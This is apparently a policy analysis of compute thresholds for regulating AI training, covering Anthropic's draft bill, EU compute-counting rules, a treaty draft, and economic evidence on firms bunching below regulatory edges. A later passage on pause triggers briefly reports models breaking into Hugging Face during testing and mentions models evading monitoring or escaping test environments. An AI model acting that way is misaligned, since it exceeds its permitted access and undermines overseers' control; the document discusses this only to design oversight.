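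That argument was stronger in 2025, when the paper appeared, than it is now. Most of Anthropic's frontier models have used no more than 10^26 FLOP, so an edge there would miss many of the models it is meant to cover. An edge at 10^25 would cover more of them, but it would also cover companies far from the frontier.

This became a political dispute in October 2026, after Anthropic had presented members of Congress with a draft bill that treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. On 17 October, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the number in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

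The bill would require much more than a report. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their advanced models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of certain catastrophes would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to warn the department, which could go to federal court for an order that stopped the developer from releasing or using the model.

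The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. So the bill sets a fairly low threshold for scrutiny and a high one for intervention. Most companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations would never face a judge, but they would still have to pay for the assessments.

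Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argued that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. He also argued that the rule would help established companies, because rich laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small firms and independent developers. This objection has some extra force because Anthropic is one of those established companies.

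The hundredfold gap is too large. The proposed edge is about fifty times below the biggest known run, and at most ten times below most of Anthropic's frontier models.

Sacks is right that many of the costs are fixed, but how much that matters depends on what the rule requires. At 10^25 FLOP, a $60,000 report adds at most 0.5% to the chip cost of a run, which is hard to describe as a threat to competition. An independent assessment costing $2 million (an invented figure) would add 4 to 17%, which a start-up would notice but a company spending billions would not. The objection is therefore weak against a reporting rule at 10^25 FLOP and considerably stronger against the bill Anthropic drafted.

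Sacks's post says "eventually", so future costs matter too. Epoch AI projects that the computation a dollar of hardware buys will grow by about 1.3 times a year. At that rate, the cost of chip time for a run of 10^25 FLOP would fall from $12–56 million to about $3–15 million in five years, which many more start-ups could afford. But better methods would also make a run of that size produce a stronger model than it does today. Whether a start-up should then be exempt depends on whether the law is meant for monitoring the companies at the frontier or any model above a certain level of danger. The two sides seem to disagree about that more than about the threshold.

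### Adding a test of the developer's size

To spare small companies without raising the edge, a law can add a test of revenue or spending, as California has done in SB 53 and proposes to do in SB 27. These tests differ considerably in the companies they cover. The three developers below are invented, and each has trained a model with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Yearly spending on AI research | Covered if revenue must exceed $500 million | Covered if research spending must exceed $1 billion |
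|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $30 million | $60 million | No | No |
| Laboratory with no product yet | None | $2 billion | No | Yes |
| Supermarket chain | $20 billion | $80 million | Yes | No |

A revenue test is easy to check from a company's accounts, but it misses an investor-funded laboratory working towards a single powerful model. This gap is serious because such a laboratory may be closer to a dangerous model than any other developer in the table. A spending test covers the laboratory and leaves out the supermarket chain, which is probably using AI to manage its stock. The spending test is harder to apply, because the company has to decide which salaries, chips and experiments count as AI research. A law could also cover any developer that meets either test, which would exempt only the start-up.

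The revenue limit for an exemption matters as well as the kind of test. For its 2024 rule, the Commerce Department treated a company as small if it had no more than $47 million in annual revenue and 1,500 employees. It concluded that no such company would reach 10^26 FLOP. That assumption is not safe at 10^25 FLOP, because a start-up with almost no revenue could pay for the run with investors' money. An exemption at $47 million would protect that start-up but would still leave far more companies covered than an exemption at $500 million.

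It is reasonable to limit an expensive duty, such as an independent assessment, to developers above a certain size. That makes less sense for a short report. Having less money doesn't make a developer's model safer, and a start-up may have weaker protection against theft. Where runs above the band are banned, an exemption would also leave officials unaware of some of the runs closest to the ceiling. It would be better to give small developers a shorter form than to excuse them from reporting.

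### Lessons from cash and chemicals

American banks have long worked under a low reporting threshold. They must tell the Treasury about cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not anything looks suspicious. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that banks and other financial businesses were filing more than 20 million of these reports a year. Law enforcement agencies had looked at only about one in twenty.

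The other nineteen may still have been useful. Nobody knows in advance which report an investigator will need, and some criminals may avoid banks because of the rule, or split their deposits to stay below the limit. But the system is tolerable largely because software fills in much of each report and a database can hold millions of them. An AI authority that received 135 reports a year could have someone read every one. If it set the edge at 10^22 and required a separate report for each experiment, it would have to work much more like the Treasury, with computers sorting the reports and officials reading only a few.

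The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with the problem by setting two thresholds. The treaty bans chemical weapons but has to let factories use some of the same substances in ordinary products. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for declaring and inspecting weapons facilities, but its rules for civilian industry are closer to a reporting band. The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules. A factory must declare a Schedule 2 chemical if it produces, processes or consumes more than a certain quantity in a year, and routine inspections begin at ten times that quantity.

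| Schedule 2 chemical | Declaration required above | Open to routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kilogram | 10 kilograms |
| Amiton and PFIB, both highly toxic | 100 kilograms | 1 tonne |
| Ingredients such as thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |

Thiodiglycol is used to make inks and dyes, but a chemist can also turn it into mustard gas. A dye factory that uses 4 tonnes a year must file a declaration and normally gets no follow-up. One that uses 15 tonnes must also admit inspectors. BZ is much closer to being a weapon, so it must be declared at a thousandth of the quantity that applies to thiodiglycol.

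An AI authority could copy this quite directly. Developers might send a one-page notice for runs above 10^23 FLOP and a full report for those above 10^25, so the authority would know about hundreds of runs but have to study only a few dozen. It could also start reporting at a smaller amount of computation for models trained on dangerous material, as Biden's order did for biological sequences. For experiments, it could use yearly totals, as the convention does. The large company imagined earlier could then declare once a year how many small runs it had completed and how much computation they had used, instead of filing 11,000 separate reports.

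## Defining what counts toward the total and what a report contains

For its FLOP limits to be clear, a law has to define which computation counts and toward which total. For example, a regulator could count small experiments toward a yearly total or toward the total for the model they helped to produce. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, there is no agreed standard for measuring training computation. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out test runs and everything done to the model afterwards.

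The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should count computation towards the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The general rule is to include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a broader count that includes all computation the developer uses on the project, even for work it later discards.

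### One project under different rules

Suppose a company trains a model partly on text generated by a larger model that it built earlier. This technique is called distillation, and the larger model is the "teacher". The figures below are invented.

| Activity | FLOP | Final pre-training only | Commission's rule | Casper and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments for this model | 1 × 10^23 | No | No | Yes |
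| First attempt, abandoned | 1.5 × 10^23 | No | No | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 10^23 | No | No | Yes |
| Generating private training text | 2 × 10^23 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Final pre-training | 4 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^23 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 0.2 × 10^23 | No | No | No |
| **Total counted** | | **4 × 10^23** | **7.5 × 10^23** | **1.6 × 10^24** |

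With a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the project would be in the middle band under the first two rules but would be prohibited under the third. If every figure were ten times larger, the project would be below the EU's threshold by the Commission's count but above it by Casper and colleagues' count.

MIRI's definitions lead to yet another answer, that the project as planned is illegal. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, which defines the terms of the September treaty, counts pre-training and post-training as separate runs, each with its own ceiling. The company's pre-training is legal at 4 × 10^23, but its reinforcement learning exceeds the post-training ceiling of 10^23.

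This could make the treaty much stricter than its headline number suggests. If reinforcement learning takes 20 to 28% of the budget, as it did in the small-model experiments described earlier, a developer reaches the post-training ceiling when the whole project uses only 3.6 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP. But the definition has loopholes. Reinforcement learning counts as pre-training if it comes before any adaptation to a particular task, and the article doesn't specify when one run ends and the next begins. The company could call its reinforcement learning two runs of 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP each. The Commission closes that gap by treating everything a developer does to a model, from the start of the large pre-training run onwards, as work on the same model and adding up the compute.

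### What to include

Chips can do arithmetic faster with shorter numbers, but less precisely. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers. MIRI's treaty counts either the total operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. It doesn't give the conversion, but its formula for chip capacity weights operations by the number of bits, which would make one 32-bit operation equal to two 16-bit ones. A run of 6 × 10^23 operations in 32-bit arithmetic would then count as 1.2 × 10^24 and exceed the ceiling. Using the higher figure also prevents developers from lowering their reported total by using shorter numbers. If the authority counted only 16-bit equivalents, a developer could perform 2 × 10^24 operations in 8-bit arithmetic and report half of them.

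The Commission doesn't count computation that helps only by teaching people something, such as exploratory research or a failed experiment in generating data. An abandoned run therefore isn't counted unless the developer reuses its parameters. Casper and colleagues object that excluding discarded work lets developers hide much of what went into a model. Counting discarded work suits a report, since the authority wants to know how much research is going on. It suits a ban less well, because a developer whose first attempt crashed would have less computation left under the limit for the second, even though the crash didn't make the model more dangerous.

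Generating synthetic data, meaning training material that a model produces, can take more computation than training on it. The Commission gives the example of a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and it counts the computation for all 100. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, while training on one takes roughly six. If the generating model and the model being trained are the same size, generating the 100 samples takes more than three times as much computation as training on the ten. Reinforcement learning is similar, because the model produces many attempts and learns from the graded results. A rule that counted only parameter updates could therefore miss most of the computation.

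The Commission exempts synthetic data that anyone can access, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. A company could exploit this exemption by publishing its data shortly before training on it. Casper and colleagues also exempt free public resources, but suggest counting anything the same developer released in, say, the six months before the project began.

Distillation is the largest gap. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from another of the company's models, R1. V3's widely quoted $6 million budget left out the cost of training R1. The Commission's draft guidelines counted the computation used to train teachers, but the final version counts only the computation used to generate the teacher's private outputs. Even Casper and colleagues' rule would exempt a teacher that someone else released for free. Under a ban, dozens of free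 models from before the agreement would be available as teachers, so a run of 10^23 FLOP could gain some of the abilities of a much larger one. Neither count would reveal this, but reporting rules could require the developer to name the teacher.

Safety work needs its own rule, because a developer close to the ceiling might otherwise skip it. The Commission and Casper and colleagues both exclude tests for dangerous abilities. Casper and colleagues would also exclude training a model to refuse criminal requests, which the Commission counts because it changes the parameters. They would require developers to justify each exemption in a form an auditor can check, since developers could label ordinary improvements as safety work. They also recommend a separate spending threshold, because a developer can replace machine-generated data with human-written data, which is expensive but uses no computation.

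### Training somebody else's model further

A company that adapts an existing model can end up with a powerful one while doing very little computation itself. In the EU, the company becomes the legal provider of the new version, with its own duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The Commission set the threshold as a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more computation.

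The hospital group imagined earlier, which wanted to adapt a large free model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, shows how much the rules differ. If it started from gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the EU threshold would be roughly 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a run costing between $2 million and $9 million. The group would be far below that threshold but above MIRI's post-training ceiling, which is 2% of the compute used to train the original model, or about 10^23 FLOP.

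A threshold of one third is probably too high for a reporting rule. Casper and colleagues note that modest further development can substantially change what a very capable model can do, and the European Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first. MIRI's limit would cover many more of the concerning modifications, but also many that raise no concern.

Under the Commission's fallback rule, a company that doesn't know how much computation the original model took, and can't estimate it, must use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For an original model below 10^25 FLOP, that is a third of 10^23. Oddly, a company adapting gpt-oss-120B would therefore become a provider at about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it couldn't estimate the model's training compute, a fiftieth of the limit that would apply if it knew the figure. California's vetoed SB 1047 avoided this problem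 with a fixed number, under which using more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model.

### When a run passes an edge by mistake

The Commission accepts two ways of estimating a run's compute before it begins. One multiplies the number of chips by the running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The other multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. For the small company's run, the first method gives 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP over 30 days and the second gives 1.0 × 10^23.

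Estimates are not always that close, and the Commission allows an error of 30%. An error of that size hardly matters for a reporting threshold, because a developer who expects to stay below the EU's threshold must keep track of its computation and notifies the Commission if the run turns out to be larger. It would be more of a problem under a ban, since a developer who planned to use 8 × 10^23 FLOP but used 30% more would finish at 1.04 × 10^24, above MIRI's ceiling.

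The September treaty makes no allowance for small mistakes. Under the article on training published by If Anyone Builds It, a government that discovers a run above the limit must report and halt it, and training can resume only with the agency's approval. Under the treaty's definitions, unauthorised development above the limits is presumed to be aimed at creating superintelligence, so a company that overshot by 1% would initially face the same suspicion as one that had built a secret data centre.

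The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem in 1974, when their Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Soviet side raised the possibility that a weapon expected to yield 145 kilotons might turn out stronger. The two countries agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not be violations, a provision that became known as the "whoops" clause. The encyclopedia article *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* notes that such a breach would still be a cause for concern and that either side could ask for consultations.

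The clause did not prevent a long dispute, because neither side could measure the other's tests precisely. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves, using a formula based mainly on tests in Nevada. As van der Vink and Paine explain in *The Politics of Verification* (1993), hot rock beneath Nevada weakens the waves, so an explosion of the same size in Kazakhstan looks bigger. The Americans had seen the problem in 1965, when they used the Nevada formula on one of their own tests in Alaska and estimated 300 kilotons, though the announced yield was 80.

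In the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) also argued that the Soviets had broken it. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, replied that such claims came from failing to allow properly for geology. Even with the best correction, a few Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit, but van der Vink and Paine found them consistent with random measurement error and Soviet compliance. If a country tests exactly at the limit and the measurements are unbiased, about half its tests will appear to exceed it.

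The treaty's remedy was for each side to give the other the true yields of two tests from each geologically distinct site, so that both could correct their formulas. But this exchange depended on ratification, which the United States put off, and it took place only in 1988. The two presidents signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the Senate approved the treaty that September. Van der Vink and Paine, who criticized the delay, believe that opponents of a full test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to avoid further limits.

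Inspectors of AI training could make the same kind of error. If they assumed that chips ran at 35% of peak speed when the real figure was 20%, a legal run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP would look like one of 1.05 × 10^24. Governments could reduce this risk by jointly measuring a few reference runs on each common type of cluster. They should do so when the agreement is signed, without waiting for ratification.

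An AI agreement could also copy the whoops clause, but with less leeway. A developer can count operations during training and stop, whereas nobody can control a bomb's yield once it explodes. A breach also leaves behind a usable model. A reasonable rule might forgive an overshoot of up to 5% if the developer reported it promptly and deleted every version of the model above the ceiling. Each country could use the rule only once or twice a year, since developers would otherwise treat 1.05 × 10^24 operations as the real limit.

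### Who reports, and when

Under MIRI's September treaty, the government files the report, even when a private company does the training. In the EU, the company files it if it intends to offer the model on the European market, wherever it is based. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal also put the duty on companies. Casper and colleagues would treat formal partners in a joint project as one developer, so that two firms couldn't each report only half of a training run.

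The three systems give officials very different amounts of warning. The American proposal's quarterly reports might have revealed a run several months before it began, while MIRI's treaty normally gives officials 30 days. The EU's two-week period begins when the developer knows the model will cross the threshold, which may be shortly before training. A company with 100,000 H100s at 35% of their peak speed could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in just over three days, so a lawful notice could arrive after the run finished.

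### What goes into the report

The EU notice is very short. It contains the estimated computation, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the developer calculated it. A developer who wants to argue that the model is harmless should add forecast or actual test scores, and the Commission strongly advises giving details such as the model's design, size and training methods.

The American proposal would have covered more, since Biden's order also included security measures and test results. MIRI goes furthest, demanding the code, access to the data and any other documents the agency requests. Each item is useful to the authority but also contains information that a competitor or thief would want.

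| Item | What the authority can do with it | What a leak could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Planned FLOP and the calculation | Decide which band the run is in | The size of the company's next model |
| Location, chips and dates | Send inspectors and identify the machines to stop | A target for theft or sabotage |
| Training code | Recalculate the total and find unfamiliar methods | Techniques that make training cheaper |
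| Data, or a description of it | Look for dangerous material, such as virus genomes | Suppliers, private records and the company's selection methods |
| Expected abilities and safety tests | Notice when a model is stronger than planned | Weaknesses that an attacker could exploit |
| Changes during the run | Keep the earlier information up to date | Which ideas worked and which failed |

The code is the hardest item to justify. MIRI needs it because inspectors can't enforce the November agreement's whitelist without seeing which methods a developer uses. An authority that only wants to know who is training what could manage with a written description. Collecting everyone's code would also be risky, because a thief who broke into the authority would get every developer's most efficient methods at once, and those are the methods MIRI wants to stop from spreading. Scher and colleagues list leaks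 of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

MIRI is more careful with data than with code, with supervised access, a record of who saw what and protections against copying. The same arrangement would work for code. Developers could describe their methods in the report, and inspectors could read the code on the company's premises if the description was unusual or the figures didn't fit.

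A light notice is also less risky if officials can ask for more information. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Three weeks later, it sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested.

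The small company's report could fit on two pages. The company would give the number of parameters (7 billion) and training tokens (2.4 trillion), the two estimates of about 10^23 FLOP, and the address of the data centre where 150 H100s would run from 1 to 31 March. It would also list the main sources of data, name any teacher model, forecast the model's scores on a few standard tests, and state who could copy the parameters. A much larger developer could attach the itemised account that Casper and colleagues recommend, with a calculation for each activity and a reason for each omission.

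The plan will change during training. The small changes that MIRI's agency approves in advance could include restarting after a hardware fault. A new kind of data, an unfamiliar method, a move to another site or a rise of more than 10% in the planned total should require an amended report before the change takes effect.

### Findings that should stop a run

MIRI's treaty allows a pause for "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". This wording is broad enough to cover unforeseen dangers, but it gives developers little idea of what to avoid and officials little support if a company challenges a pause. A list of specific triggers, with a general clause for emergencies, would be easier to defend.

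The clearest reason to stop a run is a forecast that it will exceed the ceiling. Inspectors should also stop a run if a checkpoint gives substantial help with making a biological weapon, can carry out serious cyberattacks, tries to evade monitoring or escapes its test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. A notice containing only a FLOP figure would not have warned anyone, so developers should have to report such incidents during training.

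A checkpoint that scores much higher than forecast is a less obvious warning sign. Suppose the small company forecasts a score of 60 on a set of tests at the end of training, and the model reaches it halfway through. The company may have found a much more efficient method, or it may have used a teacher model or data that it didn't declare. Inspectors could pause the run for a few days to find out which. The report includes the forecast so that inspectors have something to compare the score with.

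Undeclared copies of the parameters or a refusal to let inspectors see the data would also justify a pause, because in either case the authority might be unable to contain the model later. A late form, or an arithmetic error that doesn't change the run's band, would not justify one, because officials can correct these while training continues.

The cost of a false alarm depends mainly on the size of the cluster. A three-day pause would cost the small company about $25,000 in idle chips. For a company using 100,000 H100s, the same pause would cost between $11 million and $22 million at the rental prices used earlier. An official may need only a suspicion to stop the small company's run briefly, but should have stronger evidence before stopping the larger one, unless the possible harm is also much greater. Either order should specify what the developer must show before training can resume.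 In MIRI's version, the pause lasts until the agency considers the run safe, and the agency has no deadline for deciding.

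## Predicting how developers will respond to the edges

A developer can avoid reporting a run, and any pause that might follow, by keeping the run just below the edge. If many developers do this, the authority will receive fewer reports than the counts of existing models suggest, and the unreported models will be nearly as strong as the reported ones. Economists call this clustering below a threshold "bunching" and have measured it among employers, merging companies and firms that would rather not publish their accounts.

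Bunching happens because the full reporting duty begins at a single threshold. Runs of 0.99 × 10^23 and 1.01 × 10^23 FLOP produce almost the same model, but if reporting starts at 10^23, only the larger run needs a report. Its developer can avoid reporting by trimming the run slightly, and loses almost nothing by doing so. A developer who wants a much larger run would have to give up much more to stay below the threshold, and will usually report.

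Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, give a condition for employers that also applies to training runs. Let x be the size of run a developer would choose without the rule, T the edge, K the cost of crossing it, and v the value of a run after paying for the chips. The developer stays at the edge when K exceeds v(x) − v(T), the value lost by shrinking the run.

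### A small jump and a large one

Suppose, with invented figures, that chip time costs $300,000 for every 10^23 FLOP, and that a run four times as large is worth twice as much. Each developer picks the run size that leaves the most money after paying for chips. If that size is x, shrinking the run to the edge, T, then reduces the developer's profit by C × (√(x/T) − 1)^2, where C is the chip cost of a run of size T.

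A company's most profitable training run would use 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It would cost $450,000 and produce a model worth $900,000, for a profit of $450,000. If the company stopped at the reporting edge of 10^23 FLOP, it would spend $300,000 on a model worth about $735,000, for a profit of about $435,000. Shrinking the run by a third would therefore lose the company only about $15,000, so it would stay below the edge to avoid a $60,000 report. If the report cost only $1,000, the company would train the larger model and report it.

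A ban makes crossing far more expensive. Suppose a developer that breaks a ban at 10^24 FLOP has an even chance of being caught and losing $100 million, for an expected cost of $50 million. A developer that wanted a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would lose about $4.6 million by stopping at the ceiling, so it would obey. The table shows how far above each edge a developer's preferred run can be before the developer would do better to cross the edge than to shrink the run. The last column assumes that 100 developers prefer a run in each tenfold range of sizes.

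| Edge | Cost of crossing | Largest preferred run that a developer would shrink | Developers held at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short form at 10^23 | $1,000 | 1.12 × 10^23 | 5 |
| Full report at 10^23 | $60,000 | 2.1 × 10^23 | 32 |
| Full report at 10^25 | $60,000 | 1.09 × 10^25 | 4 |
| Ban at 10^24 | $50 million | 2.6 × 10^25 | 141 |

The ban holds back more than four times as many developers as the full report at 10^23, and almost thirty times as many as the short form. But developers who want more than 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP would still gain by breaking the ban, and the authority has the most reason to worry about them.

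Even a report that costs only $60,000 would lead some developers to shrink their runs. If the edge were at 10^25 FLOP, a developer who wanted a run 9% above it would trim the run to avoid reporting, because such a small cut loses almost nothing. Few developers would be that close, though. If a company trains one large model a year and each uses five times as much computation as the last, roughly the recent pace at the frontier, the chance that any of its runs falls within that 9% is about one in twenty.

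The example assumes that a run's value rises smoothly with its size. A developer who needs a slightly larger run to beat a competitor would lose far more by shrinking it, and would be more willing to report or to break a ban.

### French firms with 49 employees

French employers have faced a jump of this kind at 50 employees. In the years economists have studied most, a firm of that size had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its workers, and meet several other requirements. Using tax records from 1995 to 2007, Garicano and colleagues found many more manufacturing firms with 49 employees than with 50.

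They also found fewer large firms than the usual pattern of firm sizes would predict, and estimated from these two distortions that the rules cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss at 3.4% of GDP, much of it through unemployment, because French wages could not fall enough to offset that cost. With fully flexible wages, the loss would have been 1.3%.

The threshold may also have discouraged innovation. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied 182,347 French firms that started with between 10 and 100 employees. The share of firms with a patent rose with size but dipped just below 50 employees. To test whether the threshold caused the dip, they looked at how exporters responded to growing demand in their foreign markets. A 10% larger market raised patenting by about 1.1% on average, but firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much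 less.

Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by 5.7%, although the figure ranges from about 3% to 9% under plausible changes to one assumption. The harm was confined to incremental patents. A firm willing to cross the threshold had reason to pursue an invention that would take it well past 50 employees, since growing to 51 would bring the duties without much extra revenue.

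These percentages don't apply to AI, because French firms bear the cost every year and much of it grows with their payroll, whereas a report is a one-time cost for each run. The effect on the direction of research is more relevant. A developer working just below a ban gains nothing from a method that needs slightly more computation than the limit allows, so it has a strong incentive to look for methods that get better results with the same amount.

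Other economists doubt that firms really stayed so small. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, recounted employees using social security records, which list each worker, and the peak at 49 disappeared. Among firms whose true size was near 50, the share declaring too few employees on their tax forms rose from about 50% to 70%. The tax authorities seldom checked the figure, and there was no substantial penalty for a false one.

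Firms could avoid duties this way even though the law based the main ones on a different count of workers. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared number of employees reached 50, but not when the true number did. Garicano and colleagues had also got similar costs using social security data, because their estimate depends more on the shortage of larger firms than on the peak. But Askenazy and colleagues found no visible break in the corrected figures and little sign that the threshold had slowed firms' growth. The estimate of 3.4% of GDP is therefore probably too high.

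An AI authority would face the same ambiguity. If developers declared a cluster of runs at 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP, they might have trained smaller models or merely under-reported the compute they used.

### Whether a duty to give notice deters

American merger law provides a better test of reporting. Companies planning a merger above a certain value must notify the federal antitrust authorities and then wait 10 to 30 days. In 2001 a change in the law raised the minimum from about $15 million to $50 million, which cut notifications by 70%.

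In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared mergers newly exempt from reporting with larger ones that companies still had to report. He also compared mergers between competitors, which are more likely to raise prices, with other mergers. Among the newly exempt deals, investigations fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply, but there was no such rise among the larger deals. Before the exemption, companies had apparently been avoiding mergers they expected the authorities to stop.

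Wollmann's result supports a reporting rule backed by pause orders, because the merger notice came with a waiting period and a power to block the merger. The reform changed neither that power nor the legality of any deal, and only made officials less likely to find out in time. The result gives little reason to expect much deterrence if officials can read the report but have no power to act on it.

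Alec Stapp, who criticised the way journalists used the study, objected in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) that it did not show any harm to competition. This was a fair point, since a rise in mergers need not hurt customers. Wollmann has since answered it for one industry in *How to Get Away with Merger*, which examined about 4,000 changes of ownership at American dialysis clinics between 1996 and 2017, around half of them too small to report. After unreported deals that greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and their hospitalisation rate rose by 4 points from 64%.

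He estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis merger would have brought $2.1 billion in benefits for $10 million in official costs, not counting what the companies would have spent on filing. Dialysis shows how badly a size threshold can work when size is a poor guide to harm. A clinic worth $4 million may be the only competitor in town. Similarly, an AI run below the reporting edge could be dangerous if its developer had found a much better method.

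Companies also bunch deals just below the merger notification threshold. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes an unusual number of American deals just under it between 2001 and 2019. The cluster moved each year when the government changed the threshold, and it was absent in hotels and property, where companies never have to give notice. This is good evidence that the threshold caused it. Buyers often kept the stated price down by promising later payments that depended on results. A FLOP total is less negotiable than a price, but vague counting rules would give developers similar leeway.

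Some companies avoided attention by publishing less. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann found that deals with undisclosed prices rose by nearly 50% relative to other deals after the 2001 reform. If AI developers below an edge also became more secretive, researchers would find it harder to maintain the public lists of models that an authority might use to discover missing reports.

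### When the report itself is the burden

European accounting rules come closest to a pure reporting edge. Small private firms can publish a short balance sheet, while larger ones must also publish their income, which competitors can read. Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya (2018), in *Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure*, looked for bunching at the size thresholds in 12 countries. They estimate that at least 8% of firms that would otherwise have been just above a threshold kept themselves below it. Those firms gave up about 6.5% of their assets on average.

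The firms were trying to keep their accounts secret more than to avoid paperwork, since they generally had to prepare full accounts for shareholders and tax authorities anyway. Bernard and colleagues found that the bunching was concentrated in the years after the accounts became available on websites. So if an AI authority wants developers to report honestly, it should keep their reports confidential. A developer who expected rivals to see its training methods might shrink a run by much more than it would just to avoid filling in the form.

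### What AI developers might do

The least troubling response is to train a smaller model. A hospital that needs a model to read scans may find that 9 × 10^22 FLOP is enough, which saves money and avoids having to file a report. Shrinking a run to stay below a reporting edge does little harm, although officials lose some information. The authority wants developers to shrink runs that would otherwise be banned, at least until better methods make runs of the smaller size dangerous.

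Developers might also move effort into work the law doesn't count, such as buying better data or letting a finished model reason for longer. The declared run would get smaller without the model becoming weaker, so the authority would underestimate what developers could do unless it also compared test scores with declared computation.

Developers have little reason to move abroad to avoid a short report. To escape the EU's duties, for example, a company would also have to give up its European customers. A national ban gives developers a stronger reason to move. In the worked example, a developer who wanted a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would lose about $1.4 billion by stopping at 10^24, so it could afford to build a data centre in another country if it could get the chips there. The ban's supporters therefore need other governments to adopt it too.

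The same sum could tempt a developer to stay and break the rules. At a reporting edge, most breaches would probably come from ignorance, carelessness or a wish for secrecy, because the form costs so little. At a ban, the worst breaches would come from developers with a great deal to gain and the money to hide what they were doing. The French records suggest that ordinary firms may also misstate their size when they expect no one to check.

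Nobody appears to have published evidence that developers have sized models to stay below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Such evidence would be hard to find. In the worked example, a reporting requirement at 10^25 FLOP would affect only runs within 9% of the edge, and outside estimates of undisclosed runs are far too rough to detect that. There are also only a few dozen known models above 10^25 FLOP, whereas the economists studying France had about 200,000 manufacturing firms to examine.

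Anthropic has stated that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP. Better training methods explain this at least as well as bunching below California's threshold does, and the company has proposed a federal threshold ten times lower. To find out whether developers were bunching, officials would need exact compute totals from developers on both sides of the edge. Under a reporting rule, they would get totals only from developers above it, so the authority might also survey those whose runs came close.

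### Small developers and large ones

Supporters of thresholds say they protect small developers, while critics such as David Sacks say they entrench large ones. The French evidence offers some support for the first view. Garicano and colleagues estimate that, with flexible wages, the rules raised small firms' profits by about 7% and lowered large firms' profits by more than 1%. Small firms escaped the duties, and they could hire at lower wages because larger firms wanted fewer workers. Small AI developers might benefit in a similar way if a ban on large runs made chips cheaper to rent, although large companies could use the spare chips to serve customers instead.

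For evidence of what happens when smaller firms have to report, the critics can point to *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019), which compared European industries in which different shares of firms had to publish full accounts. Requiring another 10% of an industry's firms to publish was associated with a 5% fall in the share of firms that innovated. Total spending on innovation didn't fall, because a few mostly larger firms spent more. Breuer and colleagues suggest that the accounts helped large companies find the profitable niches of small ones, but they note that the largest firms had to publish anyway, so some of the shift may simply have been away from the newly regulated firms.

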